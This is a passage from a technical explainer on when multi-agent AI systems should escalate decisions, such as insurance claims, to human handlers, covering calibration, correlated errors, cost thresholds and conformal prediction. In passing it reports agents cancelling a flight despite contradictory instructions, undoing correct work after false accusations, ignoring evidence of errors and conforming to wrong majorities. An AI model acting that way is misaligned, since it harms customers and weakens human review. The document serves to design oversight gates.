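| Margin | P(y*) − P(y₂) | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Entropy | −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) | 1.30 bits |
| Change between rounds | P(y*) now − P(y*) one round earlier | 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 |
| Correctness model | σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k) | Depends on past cases |

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since any model can produce a number on request, but the numbers are usually too high. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates with three small models and found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 35 percentage points in every setting. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current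 step number.

Vote share is coarse in a small group. With three agents and a clear winner, it can only be 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 have the same effect.

The average stated confidence and the pool's top probability are the same here because all three agents favor paying. They differ when agents favor different answers. In the earlier example, where C gives 0.90 to refusing and the other two lean towards paying, the average stated confidence is 0.63, but the pool's top probability is 0.57.

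The margin shows how close the second most likely answer is to the first. Pooled probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have the same top probability, but their margins are 0.21 and 0.40. When there are only two possible answers, the top probability, the margin and the entropy all rank cases in the same order, so the insurer needs only one of them.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. For the claim it is

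0.60 × 0.737 + 0.30 × 1.737 + 0.10 × 3.322 = 1.30 bits,

where each second factor is −log₂ of the probability before it. Zero would mean certainty, and the maximum for three answers is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The claim is therefore at 82% of the maximum, which looks worse than a unanimous vote suggests.

The pool's entropy combines the agents' individual uncertainty with their disagreement. Subtracting the average of the agents' own entropies leaves only the disagreement. For the €3,200 claim, that is 0.02 bits, so nearly all the uncertainty is within the individual agents. In the example where C strongly favors refusal, the pool's entropy is almost the same, 1.29 bits, but 0.20 bits of it come from disagreement. A handler would probably want to see this case first, because C may have noticed something.

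Changes in confidence between rounds can reveal doubt that does not show in a single round. After round one, A, B and C had confidences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70 in paying, and their pooled confidence was 0.67, just above the insurer's threshold of 0.65. C's objection then lowered the pooled confidence to 0.60. If the agents had stopped after one round, the insurer would have paid immediately.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use the change as a gate. An agent's revised answer replaces its original one only if its confidence rises by more than a fitted limit τ:

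logit(c after) − logit(c before) > τ, where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

On this log-odds scale, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.75, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as only 0.20. This makes sense because the first rise halves the stated chance of error. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) proposes searching for whole patterns of rising and falling confidence that predict failure, but its results are preliminary and it concerns single agents that use tools.

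A correctness model is a separate program trained on past answers marked right or wrong. In the formula, the x's are features of a case, such as the margin and the number of rounds, the b's are fitted weights, and σ turns the total into a probability. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trained such programs on 1,500 tool calls. The features were the probability that the language model gave its own tool call and the similarity between its final output and the provisional outputs of its inner layers. For one model, a version of the calibration error fell from 0.184 to 0.040. Simply recalibrating the model's own probability lowered the error to 0.041, but the trained program was more useful for deciding which calls to run when the penalty for mistakes was high. The method requires access to the model's inner layers, which rules out most hosted models. An insurer could still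 train a simpler version on the signals in its log.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. When their errors are fully correlated, all three are right or wrong together, so the vote is right 80% of the time.

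For escalation, it matters even more how often a unanimous vote is right. Independent agents all agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 out of 0.520). Fully correlated agents agree in every case and are right in 80%. The log shows three matching votes in both situations, so the insurer can't tell from one claim whether to be 98.5% or 80% confident in a unanimous vote.

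Past cases with known outcomes can help. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors, a group of n agents carries roughly as much independent information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

agents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to models that judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.41 independent judges, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

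Hossain and colleagues say the formula describes the loss of information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The judges worked separately, without debate, so copying can't explain the correlation.

Other studies also find shared errors, using different measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. These models included GPT-4o, which is now old, but the results for the newer judges in Hossain and colleagues' study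 give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is closer to the insurer's kind of work. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote may have scored lower partly because it included weaker models. Even so, a large majority for a tempting wrong answer would have looked like strong evidence that it was right.

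The same problem affects formulas that combine stated confidences. If two agents agree and their evidence is independent, Elahi and colleagues give the combined confidence as

c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

Summing the log-odds of two agents that each report 0.80 confidence gives a combined confidence of 0.94, whereas an opinion pool would give 0.80. If the second agent merely repeated the first, 0.80 is right and 0.94 counts the same evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the summed log-odds by a weight w between 0 and 1, fitted on past cases. With w = 0.5, the combined confidence in this example is 0.80.

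The correction leaves the ranking of cases unchanged because it shrinks every score by the same factor on the log-odds scale. In tests with 30 pairs of open models on five benchmarks, the gated and combined confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a single agent or ordinary debate did. A single shared weight might fit less well in groups of three or more agents.

### Debate can raise agreement without raising accuracy

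Shared training is only one source of correlation. Agents that read each other's answers also conform. Bertalanič and Fortuna put ten copies of one model through three rounds and compared debate with a control in which every agent revised its own answer without seeing the others. For Qwen2.5-7B on hard multiple-choice questions, the results after the third round were:

| | Revised alone | Debated |
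|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the leading answer | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Extra confidence of right agents over wrong ones | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |

An operator who relied on vote share would have trusted the debating group more, although it was right less often. Stated confidence would have helped even less than before, because the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents shrank in all six combinations of model and task.

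Agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, whether or not it was right. Showing them fewer answers reduced this only slightly. On hard arithmetic, Qwen agents conformed 69.4% of the time when they saw two colleagues' answers and 73.4% when they saw nine. Often, an agent had the correct answer but the group voted for another. On the multiple-choice questions in the table, at least one debating agent had the correct answer in 74.3% of cases.

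These models are small and had no assigned roles, and the instructions showed each agent its colleagues' answers in order of stated confidence, which may have encouraged conformity. Conformity was even higher in a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter model. The same rates may not hold for current frontier models. As a simple precaution, the insurer can use the log to compute vote share from the first round, before the agents have read each other's answers, and treat later agreement as a separate signal.

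Operators can also train agents to handle confidence better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards agents for right answers and for calibrated confidence scores from 0 to 10, so that they learn when to defer to another agent. This only works for operators that can retrain their models.

### Does it help to mix different models?

Mixing models helps somewhat, but using models from three different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, 0.40 between three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

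Some of that gain is an artifact of the measure. A judge that errs 11% of the time and one that errs 34% of the time can't have an error correlation above about 0.49, even if the stronger judge fails only where the weaker one does. The measured 0.07 is well below that maximum, so the two kinds of model still seem to make different errors.

More independent votes didn't always produce better decisions. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a harder safety dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Weak judges make the votes more independent but also add errors, so whether they improve decisions depends on the task.

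*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports more hopeful results for mixing models. Across 500 everyday calculation problems, the correlations between five models' patterns of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so one model may be able to correct another. The insurer should therefore test candidate models on its own past claims and compare which claims each one gets wrong, since it can infer little about that from brand names.

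### The Argonne trace audit

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, by Jiang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, is the most detailed study of a group's stated confidence. This is the audit of 4,181 olympiad traces in which the most confident agent writes each public message. Its main part used three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b as the agents.

In one trace, three agents privately answered 27, 24 and 30 to a number theory problem whose correct answer was 27, and each stated a confidence of 78 out of 100. A fixed tie rule selected the first agent, which had the right answer, but its public message then gave 24. Although the group recovered in the next round, a log that attached the score of 78 to the public message would have recorded the agent's confidence in 27 as confidence in 24.

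In 62.4% of the cases where the public answer differed from the private one, the public answer matched no answer the agent could see in the discussion, so copying can't explain most of these changes. The changes corrected a wrong answer in 17.4% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 25.7%. In the other three combinations of model and subject, public answers were more accurate overall than private ones. The insurer therefore shouldn't ban revisions, but it should ask for a new confidence score after each one.

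Jiang and colleagues also calculated how often different rules would have picked a right answer from the same private answers:

| Rule | Right answer picked |
|---|---|
| Random usable answer | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Most confident agent | 49.7% |
| Trained correctness model | 49.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
| Perfect choice | 54.9% |

The rules barely differ because the agents were identical copies with randomness switched off, and only 1,184 of 11,122 turns contained both a right and a wrong answer. In those turns, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 57% of comparisons, with ties counting half. Across all problems, the figure was 72%. Confidence therefore separated easy problems from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones within a turn.

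This is useful for escalation, which has to rank cases. The trained correctness model reached an AUROC of 0.806 across all answers, compared with 0.721 for stated confidence. Its strongest feature was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn, so it can't help choose among agents but could help decide which cases need a human. Lin and colleagues' step-number baseline suggests the same, and the length of a discussion is easy to record.

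### How isotonic recalibration works

Isotonic regression, which Jiang and colleagues used to correct the agents' overconfidence, has four steps:

1. Collect past answers with known outcomes and sort them by stated confidence.
2. Calculate the share of right answers at each level.
3. Wherever a higher level has a lower share than the level below it, merge the two and use their combined share. Repeat until the shares never fall.
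4. Look up each new answer's stated confidence and replace it with the share for that level.

With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Share | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The share of right answers falls from 0.60 at the second level to 0.50 at the third, so the method merges the two levels, which together have 110 right answers out of 200. A new answer with a stated confidence of 0.80 then gets an adjusted confidence of 0.55.

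Jiang and colleagues fitted the correction on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, because testing it on the answers used to fit it would understate its error. In these tests, the calibration error (ECE) after the correction was 0.008. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides every log-odds value by one fitted number, left an error of 0.142. The fitted number was 4.35, which turns a stated confidence of 0.90 into 0.62.

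The Brier score is a stricter test because it also rises when confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction lowered it from 0.302 to 0.208. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.518, the overall accuracy, would have scored 0.250, so the agents' raw confidence was worse than a constant and the corrected confidence was better.

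No such gain appeared with a second model, Gemma 4 31B:

| | gpt-oss, math | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 79% | 73% | 88% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| ECE before | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.438 | 0.443 |
| ECE after | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| AUROC before | 0.721 | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| AUROC after | 0.720 | 0.630 | 0.540 | 0.530 |

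Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the scores. For Gemma on mathematics, where higher scores went with slightly lower accuracy, it can therefore only merge score levels, which gives most answers a confidence near the overall accuracy of 49%. The resulting Brier score of about 0.246 is barely better than a constant prediction would get. If the insurer's agents behaved like this, a confidence threshold would send nearly every claim to a handler or nearly none.

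### What the audit says about a 0.7 cut-off

With gpt-oss on mathematics, recalibration raised the accuracy of answers above a 0.7 confidence cut-off from 59% to 91%. But it also reduced the share of all correct answers that passed the cut-off from about 85% to about 25%, and the other correct answers would have gone to a human.

In the invented table, a cut-off of 0.70 keeps 300 answers before recalibration, 63% of them right, and 100 afterwards, 80% of them right. A cut-off of 0.90 on the raw scores would have kept the same 100, so recalibration didn't remove the errors by itself. Recalibration helps the operator understand what a cut-off means for accuracy, but how high to set the cut-off is a separate question about costs.

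A single correction may also mislead on hard cases. The raw calibration error was 0.10 on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the hardest five. If the insurer fits its correction mostly on routine claims, a corrected confidence of 0.80 on an unusual claim may still be too high.

The audit has other limits. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, its traces are not public, and some of the problems may have been in the models' training data. The same model that produced the answers also judged whether differently written answers matched. When two Gemma models judged the matches instead, the share of public answers that differed from the private ones rose from 20.4% to between 26% and 27%. Between rounds, the agents received feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution, and insurers have no such evaluator.

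The most important limit is still the lack of an end-to-end test. Using corrected scores in a live system could change which agent speaks, which could change every later message. So only a new run could show how often the group's final answers are right when they score above the cut-off.

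## Where should the escalation threshold be set?

The insurer's threshold of 0.65 was arbitrary. A better threshold can be calculated from the cost of a wrong action, the cost of a review, and how often the reviewer is right. These differ between decisions, so a single threshold rarely suits all of them. The calculation also assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that actions scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

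### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agents' answer is right, W the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a review. A system that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, escalating costs R. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

R < (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p < 1 − R/W.

With W = $400 and R = $40, the threshold is 1 − 40/400 = 0.90. At 0.90, acting and escalating both have an expected cost of $40.

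Reviewers do make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability h, escalating costs R + (1 − h) × W, and the rule becomes

p < h − R/W.

With h = 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.85, because a less reliable reviewer is less worth consulting. If the agents are right more often than the reviewer on some type of case, even a free review makes the result worse.

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of error cost to review cost, so they also apply to the €3,200 insurance claim if an error there costs ten times as much as a review. In the example's figures, paying the claim without review at a confidence of 0.60 costs $160 on average. Review costs $40 with a perfect reviewer and an average of $60, including errors, with one who is right 95% of the time, so the claim should go to a handler. The insurer's threshold of 0.65 gives the same result here, but it would allow a claim at 0.70 to be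 paid without review, at an average cost of $120. A threshold of 0.65 would be right only if an error cost about three times as much as a review.

The rule treats h as the same for every case, although escalated cases are probably harder than average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. In a simulation, the pair was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the larger model alone. Shaikh warns against taking this result seriously, because the simulated larger model did as well on hard questions as on easy ones. The insurer should estimate h from claims that handlers received, not from a sample of all claims.

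The idea is older than language models. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings for a character-recognition machine, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a case. The usual modern form is the same as the perfect-reviewer rule above. A classifier declines to answer when the highest probability it assigns to any class is below 1 minus the penalty for declining, where the penalty for an error is 1.

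### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose the three agents had given a confidence of 0.92 to paying a claim, but they are right only 60% of the time on claims of that kind. The insurer would pay because the score is above 0.90. Its average loss on such claims would be $160, four times the cost of a review.

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if the score is always too high by an amount μ, a threshold of τ works like a threshold of τ − μ. With a bias of 0.15, the insurer's threshold of 0.90 works like 0.75, and every claim with a true probability between the two goes unreviewed. The insurer could raise the threshold by 0.15 or recalibrate the score, but a single adjustment works only if the bias is the same for all cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities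 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which for the insurer would mean one for paying claims and another for refusing them.

Shaikh proves that if the threshold is calculated from the costs, the average extra cost per case is at most W times the average gap between the score and the true probability. With W = $400 and an average gap of 0.05, the insurer's extra cost is at most $20 per claim on average.

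The worst cases are those where the agents are wrong but look exactly as they do when right. When Shaikh made 30% of the wrong cases look this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% of cases to 37%, so an operator watching only that rate might have thought the agents were improving.

### Should the agents finish before the rule applies?

A system could also escalate partway through a deliberation. Waiting uses some computing time but may produce evidence that settles the matter without a human.

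In Shaikh's simulation, each answer took 40 steps, each of which took little compute. The best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jumped to 0.75, so stopping early was worthwhile only when failure was almost certain. The best policy escalated 40% of questions and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for a simpler rule that ignored the value of further evidence.

Another round of debate costs the insurer far less than a handler's time, so the insurer should usually let the agents finish. But Shaikh's simulation supplied new, independent evidence at every step, while an extra round of debate may add only agreement that the agents copied from each other.

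### How agents themselves choose between acting and escalating

An operator could skip the formula and let the agents decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that decision on four main tasks, all drawn from records of real human decisions: predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer.

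The model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how accurate it was likely to be, such as that applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved 91% of the time. It then either acted on the prediction or escalated. From these choices, the researchers estimated each model's implied threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the cost rule.

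| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio fits |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line fitted to its choices, the model would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. An insurer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would move from very cautious agents to very bold ones, even with the same instructions.

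The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the hint, they were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change this behavior in two models. The table gives the share of choices that matched the cost rule when an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the threshold at 75%.

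| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much by itself. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less.

Training worked better. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost, it made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. Only 48% to 68% of its choices were then right at a cost ratio of four.

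These were single agents answering yes-or-no questions with fixed, known costs, and more capable models have since appeared. Still, the results are a good reason not to let agents decide when to escalate. Ordinary software can compare a score with a threshold, and will do so the same way after a model update.

### Why one threshold rarely serves every decision

The insurer's agents can pay, refuse or ask for documents, and mistakes in each have different consequences. The cost ratios below are invented.

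| Decision | Cost of an error, in reviews | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pay a regular customer | 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Refuse a claim | 25 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Pay €3,200 that nobody can recover | 80 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With a single threshold of 0.90, the insurer would send many harmless document requests to a handler and make some irrecoverable payments without a handler's review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies by case, so the threshold varies too.

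When costs are unequal, the most likely answer can also differ from the cheapest one. If the agents put 0.55 on refusing and 0.45 on paying, refusing costs 0.45 × 25 = 11.25 reviews on average and paying costs 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Sending the claim to a handler costs less than either, but if no handler is available, paying is cheaper than refusing even though it is more likely to be wrong.

W is easy to underestimate for irreversible actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so its cost includes all its later consequences. If the insurer cancels a customer's policy by mistake and she then has an accident, the error costs far more than the lost premium.

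Agents do not seem to become more careful on their own when a mistake could do damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When they should have held back, the models did so on average in 58.5% of tasks that changed something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models canceled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

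A fixed gate before irreversible actions can help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undid correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again cut these over-corrections by about 72%. Simply instructing agents to produce evidence before acting cut them by about 69%, so most of the benefit may come from requiring evidence in some form.

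### Triggers other than confidence

An escalation gate can work without a confidence score. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding tool Cursor pauses for approval when it estimates that an action is risky, while Microsoft's Agent Framework supports escalation on low confidence. Novelty and unresolved objections can also trigger escalation.

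| Trigger | When it fires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The score is below the threshold | Errors the agents are sure about |
| Stakes | The action is costly or irreversible | Frequent small errors |
| Novelty | The case is unlike earlier ones | Errors on familiar-looking cases |
| Standing objection | Nobody has answered an agent's objection | Errors that no agent mentions |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains why novelty needs a separate check. A model may be unreliable because a case is ambiguous, meaning that similar cases have had different outcomes, or because the case is unlike any it was trained on. A confidence score is suited to detecting ambiguity, but it may be wrong on unfamiliar cases, since no past outcomes support it. If the insurer receives its first claim for a flying taxi, a pooled confidence of 0.95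 is weak evidence that the decision is right. The novelty check can run before the agents start, which avoids a deliberation when the case is escalated, but it then can't use anything the agents find out.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for an objection trigger. It examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the logs, and the study included only failures, so it cannot show how often successful runs contain similar warnings. That rate matters because a trigger that fires on every stray remark would send nearly everything to a human.

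An objection trigger also works only if an agent objects. It would have caught the €3,200 claim, where agent C questioned the invoice date, but not the payment on the expired policy, where C had the policy and said nothing. To catch cases like the second, the insurer would need a separate reader that searches the log for contradictions that no agent raised. In the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, such a reader was among the controls that would have reached most of the failures.

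Operators can combine triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates a decision if confidence is below the threshold, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than the agent may spend. Each added condition catches more errors but also stops more sound decisions. If three triggers each fire independently on 10% of sound decisions, together they stop 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. It proposes blocking dangerous actions, letting low-risk ones through, and sending only the rest to a human.

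The insurer doesn't need a separate trigger for large payments, because the size of a payment can go into W, which raises the threshold automatically. But a claim that is novel or has unanswered objections should go to a handler whatever its score, because both cast doubt on p itself.

### How risk builds over several steps

A threshold for single steps can also hide the risk of a whole task. Suppose the agents must read the policy, check the invoice and estimate the repair before paying, and each step is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, all three are right with probability

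0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Every step meets the 0.90 threshold, but the probability that all of them are right, which the payment depends on, is only 0.729. Paying without a review therefore has an expected loss of 0.271 × $400, or about $108, compared with $40 for a review. For the whole chain to reach 0.90, each step would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

But errors are rarely independent. Depending on how they overlap, the probability that all three steps are right can range from 0.70 to 0.90. In longer tasks, multiplying the step probabilities can give a very inaccurate estimate. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 completed single steps 94.9% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 35% over 20 steps, but the model succeeded in 72.7% of such chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result. *Beyond the Leaderboard*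 (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would imply because agents seldom detect and undo early mistakes. The insurer should therefore use its log to measure how often whole chains end correctly and apply the threshold to that figure.

The insurer should apply the rule before each irreversible step, using the probability that everything up to that point is right. In the 95 failed runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through and had no visible effect until much later. A check just before payment can still stop the payment, but it comes too late if an agent has already canceled the policy because of the same error.

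Approving actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that reviewers should judge the consequences of a sequence instead of each call. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read a customer's medical report, summarize a claim and email a garage. A handler who saw each request separately might approve all three, but in sequence they may reveal the customer's injuries to the garage.

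## Can an escalation rule guarantee a limit on errors?

The cost rule gives the insurer the right threshold only if its confidence scores are calibrated, and agents' stated confidence usually isn't. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from past cases and works even with badly calibrated scores. It can guarantee a limit on errors, but only on average over many claims and only while the claims and agents remain similar to those in the past cases. In tests on groups of agents, it caught about as many errors as ordinary thresholds did.

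### How split conformal prediction works

The method needs past cases with known right answers that nobody used to build or tune the system. The word "split" refers to setting these cases aside. The insurer first picks α, the share of claims on which it will tolerate losing the right answer. It then takes four steps:

1. Run the agents on each of n past claims and compute the score s = 1 − P(right answer), where P is the opinion pool. A high score means that the agents gave the right answer little probability.
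2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new claim, keep every answer whose pooled probability is at least 1 − q. These answers form the prediction set.
4. Act if the set contains exactly one answer. Otherwise, send the claim to a human.

With 19 past claims and α = 0.10, the position is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so q is the 18th lowest score. If the new claim is of the same kind as the past ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when sorted among theirs. In 18 of those places it is no higher than q, so the right answer stays in the set with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds however poorly the agents estimate their own confidence, although poor estimates make the sets larger.

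The "+ 1" accounts for the new claim. With ten past claims and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth lowest score. The ninth would cover only 9 of the 11 places where the new claim's score could rank, or 82%. A 99% target needs at least 99 past claims. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the highest score, and the only safe choice is to keep every answer.

The €3,200 claim had pooled probabilities of 0.60 for paying, 0.30 for refusing and 0.10 for asking for documents. What happens to it depends on q:

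| q | Lowest probability kept | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Pay, refuse | A handler chooses between two candidates |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | Pay | The insurer pays |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | Empty | A handler reviews the whole claim |

The claim in the last row deserves a full review even though a low q means that the agents have a good record. Agents with that record usually assign at least 0.70 to the right answer, so it is unusual for no answer to reach that level.

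When q is above 0.5, whether the system acts usually depends on the second-ranked answer, while an ordinary threshold applies only to the leading answer. At q = 0.75, the insurer pays without review only if every answer except paying is below 0.25.

### What exactly does the guarantee cover?

In symbols, the guarantee is

Pr(the prediction set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this probability "coverage". It is an average over all claims, so a claim with only "pay" in its set doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being one the insurer should pay.

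The guarantee limits wrong actions. The system acts on a wrong answer only when the right one is missing from the set, which at α = 0.05 happens on at most 5% of all claims on average. The limit is much weaker for the claims the system decides by itself. If it acts on 20% of claims, errors on 5% of all claims could mean that a quarter of its decisions are wrong.

The insurer also has to choose the round in advance. Suppose the set for a claim contains only "pay" after round one, and C's objection brings "refuse" back in round two. A system that always waits for round two would escalate the claim, but one that stops as soon as a single answer remains would already have paid it. Stopping early in this way adds a chance of acting on a wrong answer in every round, so with four rounds at α = 0.05, the misses could add up to 20% in the worst case. Setting α to 0.0125 in every round would restore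 the 5% limit but make the sets larger.

### The wrong-consensus test

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Three agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, debated for four rounds. The researchers computed q for each of eight subjects on a random half of the 8,312 questions and tested it on the other 4,158.

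Coverage was close to the 95% target, between 93.0% and 97.6% depending on subject and round. Over 20 repeats of the random split, average coverage was between 94.4% and 95.6%.

They also counted how often debate led to a wrong consensus. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and by the last round they all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%. The share was already 14.2% after the first exchange. It was highest in law, at 34.8%, and lowest in mathematics, at 12.1%. On another 117 questions, the agents agreed from the start and ended up unanimous and wrong, which brings the total to 586, or 14.1% of all test questions. Unanimity was therefore a poor reason to act, although debate still raised the accuracy of a majority vote in every subject, including from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering.

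At the last round with α = 0.05, the rule would have sent a human 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the agents were unanimous but wrong, because it kept more than one answer for them. It would also have sent 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the agents were unanimous and right. That is 480 errors and about 1,095 correct answers, so roughly one in three of these escalated cases would be an error. Of the unanimous answers that the rule let through, about 96% were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers.

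These averages hide large differences between subjects. The table compares the conformal rule with a plain threshold that acts whenever the leading answer has a pooled probability of at least 0.95:

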